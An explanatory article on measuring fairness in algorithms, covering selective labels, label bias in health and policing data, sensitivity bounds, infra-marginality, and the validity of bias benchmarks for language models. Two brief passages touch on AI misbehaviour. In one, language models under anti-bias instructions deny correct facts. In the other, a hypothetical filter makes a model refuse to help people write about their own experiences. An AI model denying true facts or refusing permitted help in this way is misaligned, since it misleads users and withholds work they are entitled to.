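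In the earlier loan example, the lender approved 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repaid, and 38 in group B, of whom 32 repaid. It refused 50 people in group A and 62 in group B. Group A's true positive rate is 40/40, or 100%, if all 50 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 40/90, or 44%, if all 50 would have repaid. The range for group B is 34% to 100%. The gap between the groups could be anything from 56 points in favour of group B to 66 points in favour of group A. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores outcomes.

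A developer with a new model can get a single number by testing it only on past borrowers, and then correct the model until its true positive rates among those borrowers are equal across demographic groups. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the corrected model can still be unfair to the applicants it will assess.

### How a corrected model stays unfair

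Kallus and Zhou distinguish the training population, whose outcomes the developer has, from the target population, on which the model will be used. In either population, the inequity of opportunity, *ε<sub>A,B</sub>*, is group A's true positive rate minus group B's, also called the equal opportunity difference. The correction makes this difference zero in the training population. If it is not zero in the target population, Kallus and Zhou call it residual unfairness.

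Suppose two groups each have 400 creditworthy applicants with the same spread of credit scores. In the past, a bank approved all 400 in group A but only those in group B who scored at least 0.8.

| Score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Group A, in the records | Group B, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

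The developer wants to approve half of the creditworthy people in each group. In the records, a cutoff of 0.8 does that for group A and a cutoff of 0.9 does it for group B. When the bank applies these cutoffs to everyone, it approves 200 of the 400 creditworthy applicants in group A but only 100 of the 400 in group B. The correction created this gap, since a cutoff of 0.8 for both groups would have been fair. In the records, however, that shared cutoff would have appeared to favour group B, with a true positive rate of 100% against 50% for group A.

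For any cutoff *θ*, let Δ be a group's true positive rate in the target population minus its rate in the records. Because the correction makes the two rates in the records equal, they cancel, and

$$\epsilon_{A,B}^{\text{target}} = \Delta_A(\theta_A) - \Delta_B(\theta_B).$$

In the example, Δ is zero for group A and −25 points for group B, so the residual unfairness is 25 points.

Real lenders usually turn away low scorers from both groups, so past borrowers in each group have unusually high scores. Kallus and Zhou proved that the corrected model still disadvantages the more harshly screened group if that group's scores shift more than the other group's across the relevant range of cutoffs. In their simulated loan data, this happened for every corrected model whose true positive rate in the records was between 58% and 95%.

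Which group a corrected model disadvantages depends on how the screening worked. In a set of credit card records, Kallus and Zhou hid the cardholders with the lowest incomes and corrected for age using the rest. Over a range of cutoffs, the corrected models disadvantaged people under about 32. When they instead hid those with the lowest income per dependant, the corrected models disadvantaged the older group.

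No residual unfairness arises if the past screening depended only on group membership. If the bank had picked half of group B at random, its records would contain fewer people from group B but the same mix of scores, and the correction would work for everyone. Kallus and Zhou consider such cases rare, because screening usually also depends on other characteristics, such as where people live.

### Stop and frisk in New York

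Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and questioned people in the street and sometimes searched them. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around 90% produced no evidence of a crime. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a search would find an illegal weapon, and imagined that the police used it to choose whom to stop. The researchers then corrected the model in two ways and estimated what would happen across the whole city. The table shows the share of innocent people whom the model would target.

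| | Corrected for equal opportunity | Corrected for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |

The equalized odds correction also made the model miss 20% of people carrying weapons in every group in the records. Citywide, it missed an estimated 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people, so white people were less likely to be stopped whether or not they were armed.

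The citywide figures come from reweighting, in which each person in the records stands for a number of similar people in the target population. For someone with characteristics *x* in group *g*, the weight is

$$w(x, g) = \frac{\Pr(\text{in target population} \mid x, g)}{\Pr(\text{in records} \mid x, g)}.$$

Suppose the bank in the example had approved one in ten of the creditworthy applicants in group B with scores of 0.6 and 0.7. The records would contain ten people at each of those scores, and each person would count as ten in the weighted rate. With a cutoff of 0.9, the unweighted true positive rate for group B would be 100/220, or 45%, and the weighted rate would be the correct 25%.

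Reweighting depends on two assumptions. The first is overlap, meaning that the records include at least some people of every kind. In the original example, the records contain nobody from group B with a score of 0.6 or 0.7, so no weight can recover those applicants. The second is that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay whether or not the bank approved them. This fails if a loan officer noticed something in an interview that was not recorded, and it can also fail if the most creditworthy applicants take a better offer elsewhere.

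The New York estimates needed a further assumption, because police records omit people whom officers did not stop. Kallus and Zhou used census survey data on race in each precinct. They assumed that residents of each race in a precinct otherwise had the same characteristics as the people of that race whom officers stopped there. Those characteristics include the officers' stated reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which most residents would presumably show less often. The citywide percentages are therefore uncertain, but the study shows that equal error rates in the stop records do not guarantee equal error rates in the city.

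Newer methods combine a model of who gets selected with a model of outcomes. Their estimates can be accurate if either model is right, as long as no unrecorded factor affects both selection and outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds on this approach to evaluate a model for a new population that has no recorded outcomes yet.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Complete records can still contain the wrong outcome, an error called label bias when it differs between groups. The best-known case is the medical algorithm mentioned earlier, which predicted patients' costs to find those who needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

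The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with white patients.

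To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors also reviewed patients with lower scores, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

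Predicting a different outcome helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the predicted outcome from cost to an index of cost and health, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

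### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

The hospital had better data on illness in its own files, but courts have no such record of who reoffended. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter less.

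A fairness metric based on arrests can show no gap between two groups even when their true error rates differ. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each group, and police arrest everyone in group A who reoffends. In group B, 100 people reoffend without being arrested, and the tool had flagged only ten of them as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B, judged by arrests | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
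| Reoffenders | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 280 | 280 | 290 |
| Non-reoffenders | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 120 | 120 | 110 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 22% |

The tool misses reoffenders in group B far more often than in group A, but an auditor using the arrest records would find that it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

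Wrong labels can also make a system appear to improve as it gets worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in images, using deliberately corrupted outlines. On a dataset of celebrity faces, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%. The gap measured against the clean outlines rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

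In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group.

### Calculating what an error could hide

If nobody knows how many labels are wrong, an analyst can assume an upper limit and calculate the range of disparities possible within it. This is called sensitivity analysis. The analyst usually repeats the calculation with several limits to see when the conclusion changes.

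For hidden reoffenders, the calculation is short. Let TP, FN, FP and TN be the four outcomes as shares of the group, judged by arrests, and let *α* be the share of the group that reoffended without arrest. The true rates, marked with asterisks, must satisfy

$$\frac{FN}{FN + TP + \alpha} \le FNR^* \le \frac{FN + \alpha}{FN + TP + \alpha},$$

$$\frac{FP - \alpha}{FP + TN - \alpha} \le FPR^* \le \frac{FP}{FP + TN - \alpha}.$$

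Both rates are lowest if the tool flagged every hidden reoffender and highest if it flagged none. The lower limit on the false positive rate assumes at least as many false positives as hidden reoffenders. For group B in the example, *α* is 0.1, so the true false negative rate lies between 24% and 44% and the true false positive rate between 4% and 24%. Although the two groups' measured false negative rates are equal, group B's true rate could therefore be anywhere from six points lower than the other group's to 14 points higher.

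Fogliato and colleagues used these limits to re-examine COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants but missed some by white defendants. If hidden reoffending by 12% of white defendants made the true base rates equal, most ways of dividing those people between the high-risk and low-risk labels would make the racial gaps in error rates larger than ProPublica measured. Some readers of the impossibility theorems had attributed the gaps to unequal base rates, which could not be the explanation in that case.

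The evidence that COMPAS was well calibrated is fragile. The tool would have failed a standard calibration test if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended undetected. Evidence of poor calibration can be fragile too. The researchers built another tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but that finding could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

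### Limits on hidden confounding

A similar method works for selective labels when an unrecorded factor, called a hidden confounder, may have affected both the decision and the outcome. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. They compared applicants who received a loan with those who did not, because the bank refused them or they turned the loan down.

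They assumed that people without a loan were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, but no more than *Γ* times as likely. If borrowers of one type default 10% of the time and *Γ* is 1.5, similar people without a loan would default between 10% and 15% of the time. Setting *Γ* to 1 gives the same result as assuming no hidden confounding.

Among people who received loans, the credit score's mean squared error was about 24% higher for those with below-median incomes (0.169) than for the rest (0.136). The disparity could disappear only if *Γ* was at least 1.69. The comparison was much less certain when accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, which shows how well a score ranks defaulters above people who repay. This was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the other, but with *Γ* at only 1.25, the score could have been more accurate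 for either group.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied the idea to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would stay the same if the person had belonged to another group, with everything that group membership does not affect held fixed. One of their models predicts law students' first-year grades from the parts of their earlier grades and admission test scores that race does not explain. It assumes that no hidden factor links those parts. The researchers allowed the parts to be correlated and measured how much the predictions would then change with race.

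The unfairness generally grew as they allowed more correlation, but it stayed below the level they reported for ordinary predictors, whether or not those predictors used race as an input. The comparison is rough because they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness as the distance from the fair model's predictions.

Several small problems together can make a metric uninformative. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard fairness datasets for wrong labels, selective samples and the effects of an organisation's other policies, such as a bank's interest rates, which can affect who repays. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult census data, they found that if 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, the violation could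 be as large as the metric's maximum value.

That is a worst case, but it is less surprising when the group is small. If qualified members of a small group make up 4% of a dataset, errors in 5% of labels could affect every one of them. In tests across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust metric, and metrics based on predictive value were the most fragile. An auditor who wants a dependable number may therefore prefer demographic parity, although it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

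### Who sets the limit

Critics can object that the limit itself is unmeasured. Nobody knows how many white reoffenders in Broward County avoided arrest, and the Australian bank cannot check *Γ* without the repayment data it lacks. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot determine the strength of hidden confounding from data, and they leave experts to judge what is plausible. A developer could choose a small limit and report a reassuringly narrow range. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

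The objection has less force when an analyst reports the point at which a conclusion fails. Readers can then decide whether people without loans could plausibly be 1.69 times as likely to default. A finding that 20 hidden reoffenders can overturn is weak under almost any reasonable limit. In less extreme cases, the method may leave the question open.

Recorded factors can serve as a benchmark for how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain a disparity. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied who received Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug. They estimated patients' risk from data collected before the drug was available, when no treatment decision could have affected the outcomes. They found that a hidden factor as strong as important recorded ones could not explain the racial disparity in treatment. A stronger hidden factor still could,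 but critics would have to argue that one exists.

Some questions can be answered without assuming any limit on the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers the case where accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates. If no possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could then show that a better algorithm exists without knowing exactly how biased the current one is.

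### Collecting the missing outcomes

A lender could learn about refused applicants by approving some of them at random. If it approved 500 from each group, it could estimate each group's repayment rate to within about four percentage points. In the loan example, however, 54 of the 62 refused applicants in group B would default. At that rate, 500 random approvals would lead to about 435 defaults, which would hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Approving only people just below the cutoff would lead to fewer defaults, but the lender would learn little about the rest.

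Some courts already assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of Black defendants, and 27% of all the Black defendants assigned to that judge are released and then rearrested. The other 10% have unknown outcomes, so the rearrest rate if everyone were released would be between 27% and 37%. A strict judge who releases 60% would leave a range 40 points wide. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such differences between judges to narrow the bounds. Their method assumes that the choice of judge affects rearrest only through the decision to release.

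Randomisation does not correct labels, since a randomly released defendant can still commit a crime without being caught. To correct them, an auditor needs a second measurement that does not share the first one's errors. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and hypertension than white patients with the same score. These measurements also have gaps, because a hospital has test results only for patients who were tested.

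An employer worried about prejudiced performance ratings could ask independent reviewers to reassess a random sample of work without knowing employees' race. If they found errors in 25 of 500 ratings, the error rate would be about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The employer could use that figure instead of an assumed limit and check whether the errors fell mainly on one group. The reviewers would have to be more reliable than the managers, and any prejudice in how managers assigned the work would remain. Reviewers cannot do the same for crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using surveys in which people report their own offences, but those answers may also be wrong, and more often in one group than in another.

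## The view that the metrics measure the wrong thing

Many social scientists would object that even an exact measurement of disparity might not measure unfairness. Their objection would stand even if an auditor knew every applicant's race and the right decision about each of them, and had tested so many people that chance no longer mattered.

### Concepts that nobody can observe

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this objection to computer science from psychology, education and political science. Researchers in those fields study constructs, concepts they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. To measure one, they choose something observable and assume a link between the two, a step called operationalization. Income is a simple operationalization of socioeconomic status, but by that measure a wealthy artist with low earnings ranks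 alongside someone who is poor.

A bad choice of measure can cause unfairness by itself. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures the quality of employees by their average salary over the last three years. A promotion tool built on that measure would favour groups that already earn more. A fairness metric would not reveal the problem if it also used salary as the true outcome.

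Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it essentially contested because people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica wanted Black and white defendants to face comparable errors, while Northpointe wanted a high score to mean the same thing for both groups. Each side chose a metric that fit its idea of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, and that arguing in mathematical terms hid the disagreement from the people most affected by the tool.

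### Testing the false positive gap

Social scientists check a measurement for reliability and for construct validity, the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to measure. Both checks can apply to a fairness metric, such as the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found (45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants).

A reliable measurement gives similar results at different times if the thing it measures has not changed. Some US school districts score teachers with a statistical model, and one experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. To test whether the false positive gap is reliable, an analyst could recalculate it for the following year's defendants. If the tool, the courts and the police had not changed, the gap should again be about 22 points.

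Jacobs and Wallach describe seven tests of construct validity. Face validity is whether the results look plausible, and a gap of this kind does, given the history of unequal policing in the US. The gap does less well on content validity, which is whether the metric covers the whole concept and nothing else. It counts an arrest as a crime, treats a score of 5 the same as a score of 10, and leaves out Northpointe's idea of fairness.

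A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with validated measures of the same concept. An analyst might check this by recalculating the false positive gap from defendants' own reports of their offences. Agreement with a second measure based on arrests would be weak evidence, since both would contain the same errors. A metric has discriminant validity if it does not track a different concept. The false positive gap may lack this validity because it can grow when one group's base rate rises, even if the tool treats everyone as before.

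A metric has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that did not go into it, such as how long people who would not reoffend spend in jail before trial. If judges ignored the scores, a large gap might not predict any difference in jail time. A metric has hypothesis validity if its results support well-founded hypotheses about the concept. For example, one would expect criminal history to explain part of the gap, and Chouldechova found a smaller gap after adjusting for prior offences and other factors.

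The last test, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the metric. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine that prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. The new defendants are unlikely to commit violent crimes, so courts release them. Suppose the tool had flagged 450 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, and the new policy adds 500 more such defendants, none of whom the tool flags. The false positive rate falls from 45% to 30%. By this metric, the county would appear to have become fairer to Black residents, even though it had started prosecuting more of them.

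Validity is a matter of degree, so a metric can do badly on one test and still be useful. The tests are also practical. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) proposes a measure of gender stereotypes in search rankings and uses the same list of tests to assess it.

### Different error rates under one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates as a measure of fairness because these rates usually differ between groups even when a court holds everyone to the same standard and estimates every person's risk perfectly.

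Suppose each defendant has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and the court detains everyone with a 60% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| 20% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| People who would not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, detained | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, but its false positive rate is three times as high for group A as for group B. The rate is an average over everyone who would not reoffend, including people far below the threshold. Group B has more of those people, and they lower the group's rate. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the metric depends on people away from the margin, which is the threshold where the court has to decide.

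The court could equalise the rates by releasing two thirds of the high-risk people in group A, about 333 people, of whom 200 would reoffend. Or it could detain 200 low-risk people from group B, of whom 160 would not have reoffended.

The case for one threshold comes from weighing costs. Let *r* be a person's risk, *b* the value of preventing a crime and *c* the cost of detaining someone. Detention does more good than harm on average when

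$$rb \ge c, \quad \text{or} \quad r \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, the risk threshold for detention is 25% for everyone. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates there would be to use separate thresholds of 17% and 31%. Their text assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this seems to be a slip, since the rates can only become equal if white defendants have the lower threshold. Courts would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk but release Black defendants with the same risk.

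A higher false positive rate does not show that a tool has worse information about a group either. In the same data, risk scores ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants (an area under the curve of 0.76 against 0.75). Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by replacing the scores of high-risk and low-risk people with their average. The false positive rates became equal when the area under the curve for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is random guessing.

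Tests of human decisions have the same weakness. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, an auditor may infer that the bank held them to a higher standard. But suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and most approved borrowers have a 95% chance in one group and a 75% chance in the other. Repayment rates will differ although the standard is the same. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that such differences in risk can make the results misleading in practice. The paper's alternative test estimates the threshold applied to each group together with the group's spread of risk.

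In an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to college admissions. They prove that several popular fairness definitions would almost always lead to a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have chosen. They would prefer that policymakers directly compare the consequences of different policies. They also cite a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in tools used before trial, but did not pass.

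### What error rates still show

Error rates still show who is harmed by mistakes. In the example, one in three people in group A who would not have reoffended goes to jail, compared with one in nine in group B. That disparity remains even when people with equal risks are treated equally, and a community may reasonably object to it. An auditor can also report the number of people wrongly detained. In the drug enforcement example, that number would stay at 450 while the error rate fell.

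The other reply is that one threshold is fair only if the risk scores are sound. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree, and give the example of a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code. Suppose 100 people apply from a mostly Black area. Sixty have a 90% chance of repaying and forty have a 40% chance, so the average is 70%. If the bank gives all of them a score of 70% and requires 80%, it refuses everyone, including the sixty with a 90% chance. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for every area, but a comparison of true positive rates would show that the bank approves none of the people in this area who would repay.

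Scores can also be wrong for a whole group. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that detained everyone with a 7 would hold women to a harsher standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. Errors in the recorded outcome also make scores wrong, so Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences.

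A gap in error rates between groups is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show on its own whether a court held the groups to different standards, relied on bad scores, or faced groups with different risks.

### What the metrics leave out

Other critics object to the whole approach of judging a system by its outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that computer scientists make fairness tractable by leaving out the social setting, and that this can make their corrections ineffective or even dangerous. They describe five resulting traps, including the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, a metric usually covers a tool's recommendations, although a person may make the final decision. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw a tool's risk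 estimates rated Black defendants as riskier than the tool did, on average, and white defendants as less risky. Such adjustments could lead to unequal jailing even if the tool's error rates were equal.

Measuring bias also requires deciding which groups to compare and at what level. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. But in four of the six largest departments, women had the higher admission rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether the university treated women unfairly depends partly on whether it should be held responsible for how many places each department offers, and no one can determine that from either set of percentages. People can also dispute the groups themselves, since categories of race and gender vary between cultures and over time.

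The metrics also don't address the more basic question of whether the system should exist. Selbst and colleagues use the term "solutionism trap" for the failure to see that the best solution may not involve technology. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* lists questions for developers based on this idea, such as whether a technology will devalue social values that can't be quantified. In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Balayn and Gürses warn that some machine learning tasks revive discredited ideas such as physiognomy, the practice of judging character from faces. Software that claimed to identify criminals by their faces could have the same error rates for every race and still be indefensible.

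Balayn and Gürses also argue that a policy of correcting bias lets technology companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. They want regulators to limit that discretion and to let affected people demand audits and challenge or ban harmful systems.

Defenders of fairness metrics answer that bias is even harder to contest if nobody measures it. Before ProPublica published COMPAS's error rates, a defendant in Broward County had little evidence that the system treated Black people differently. Because Obermeyer and colleagues had counted patients' illnesses, they could show a manufacturer that its algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A company can more easily dismiss a complaint that its system is unjust in some unmeasured way.

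This answer is a strong argument against giving up measurement, but few of the critics want to do that. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state and test their assumptions, and Balayn and Gürses call for more independent audits. The disagreement is over how much a good result should count for. A company that has closed one gap has answered one complaint, but the critics deny that this entitles it to call the system fair.

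### Bias without a definition

The problem is worse with language models because researchers often do not say what they mean by bias. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Of these, 16% gave vague reasons or none for studying bias, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead.

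Different papers used "racial bias" to mean different things. In some, it meant that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words. In others, it meant that a toxic-language detector rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how a system represents Black people and the second how it treats text they write, so a model could improve on one and not the other.

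Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers they surveyed gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many others measured stereotypes and justified this by citing hypothetical later effects, such as effects on the screening of job applications, which they did not measure. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also regard representational harm as worth studying even if it never leads to allocational harm.

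### Tests that reward ignoring differences

The right answer to a question sometimes depends on which group it mentions. For example, a US clothing store that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. Yet many tests assume that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group is mentioned. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found this assumption in 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models.

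Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let *A* be the number of questions in the first half that a model gets right, and *W* the number in the second half where it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1{,}000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

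A model needs to do well on both. If it singled out the expected group in 900 questions of each half, its difference awareness would be 0.9 but its contextual awareness only 0.5.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on older fairness tests, including BBQ, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests, where random guessing would score about 0.33. Models with more general knowledge tended to have better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation denied it after such an instruction.

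Four of the benchmarks test facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum from a given country. The other four depend on values. In one of these, the question is whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, and "Black Americans" is counted as correct. A low score there may reflect political disagreement rather than a failure to understand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept instead of averaging all eight. The factual benchmarks are therefore the stronger evidence that a model can appear fair on older tests because it fails to recognize real differences between groups.

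### Harms without an agreed unit

An auditor can count refused loans and put a price on them, but has no comparable unit for measuring demeaning portrayals, stereotypes or the omission of a group from a story. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is therefore a problem of social science measurement, using demeaning text as their main example.

They divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term such as "demeaning text". Researchers narrow this to the second level, the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition of what to look for. They might choose which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The third level is the instruments,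 such as instructions for labelers and a rule for adding up their labels. The fourth is the measurements themselves.

In this example, the measurement is the total number of times the patterns occur, so every pattern counts equally. A passage that compares a group to a disease once scores 1, and a passage that compares it to furniture three times scores 3, though many readers would find the first more demeaning. Another team could give the disease comparison a weight of five, and no observation would show which weighting was right.

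People from the groups concerned might reject the definition of bias because the list of patterns leaves out common slurs and the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Using the results can also do harm if a developer suppresses every passage the instrument flags, because the model may then refuse to help people from these groups write about their own experiences.

Wallach and colleagues criticise two widely used tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for being built directly on a loose definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group could be a stereotype, and they may have disagreed with one another.

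Some developers reply that existing tests work well enough, or that checking a test against labelled data is enough. Wallach and colleagues answer that systems now affect too many people for rough tests to be good enough, and that commonly used labels may be invalid. Their proposal does not supply the missing unit, and they concede that getting researchers to adopt it would take a lot of work. Its main advantage is that people who cannot read code could dispute a written definition before anyone builds a test on it.

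### What bias benchmarks have in common

If several benchmarks measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety topics such as bias and 17 on capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is meant to measure. They then dropped eight because most models scored too similarly or answer formatting had distorted the results.

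For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation *ρ*, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Benchmarks for the same concept should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with benchmarks for other concepts (discriminant validity).

Results on capability benchmarks generally correlated with one another, but results on bias benchmarks often did not, and many of their correlations were near or below zero. Bias results depended more on a test's design than on the group it concerned. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender questions. The opposite should have been true if the tests measured gender bias and racial bias as separate concepts.

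Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks had the wrong label. For BBQ, they used accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, and calculated

$$\text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with reasoning tests} - \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with other bias tests}.$$

The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning than to bias. This may be because poor reasoning can produce the same answers as bias. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. It might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it fails to notice that the text gives no answer.

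DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was more closely related to knowledge tests, by 0.14. It gives a model details such as a person's age, education, race and sex, asks it to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises it if the rate of such predictions differs between groups. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to do worse, perhaps because they had learned more about real differences in income.

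Weak agreement between bias benchmarks could mean that bias is several separate things, as Blodgett and colleagues' examples suggest, and that a model can have one without another. Each benchmark might then be valid for its own kind of bias, but no single score could represent bias in general.

A different weakness of the BBQ finding is that Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a thesis on capability tests, reports that the common factor behind many scores is often little more than a model's size. If larger models do better on most tests, BBQ accuracy could rise along with reasoning scores even if it also measured bias. The finding did hold separately for models released before and after October 2024, so it does not depend on one generation of models.

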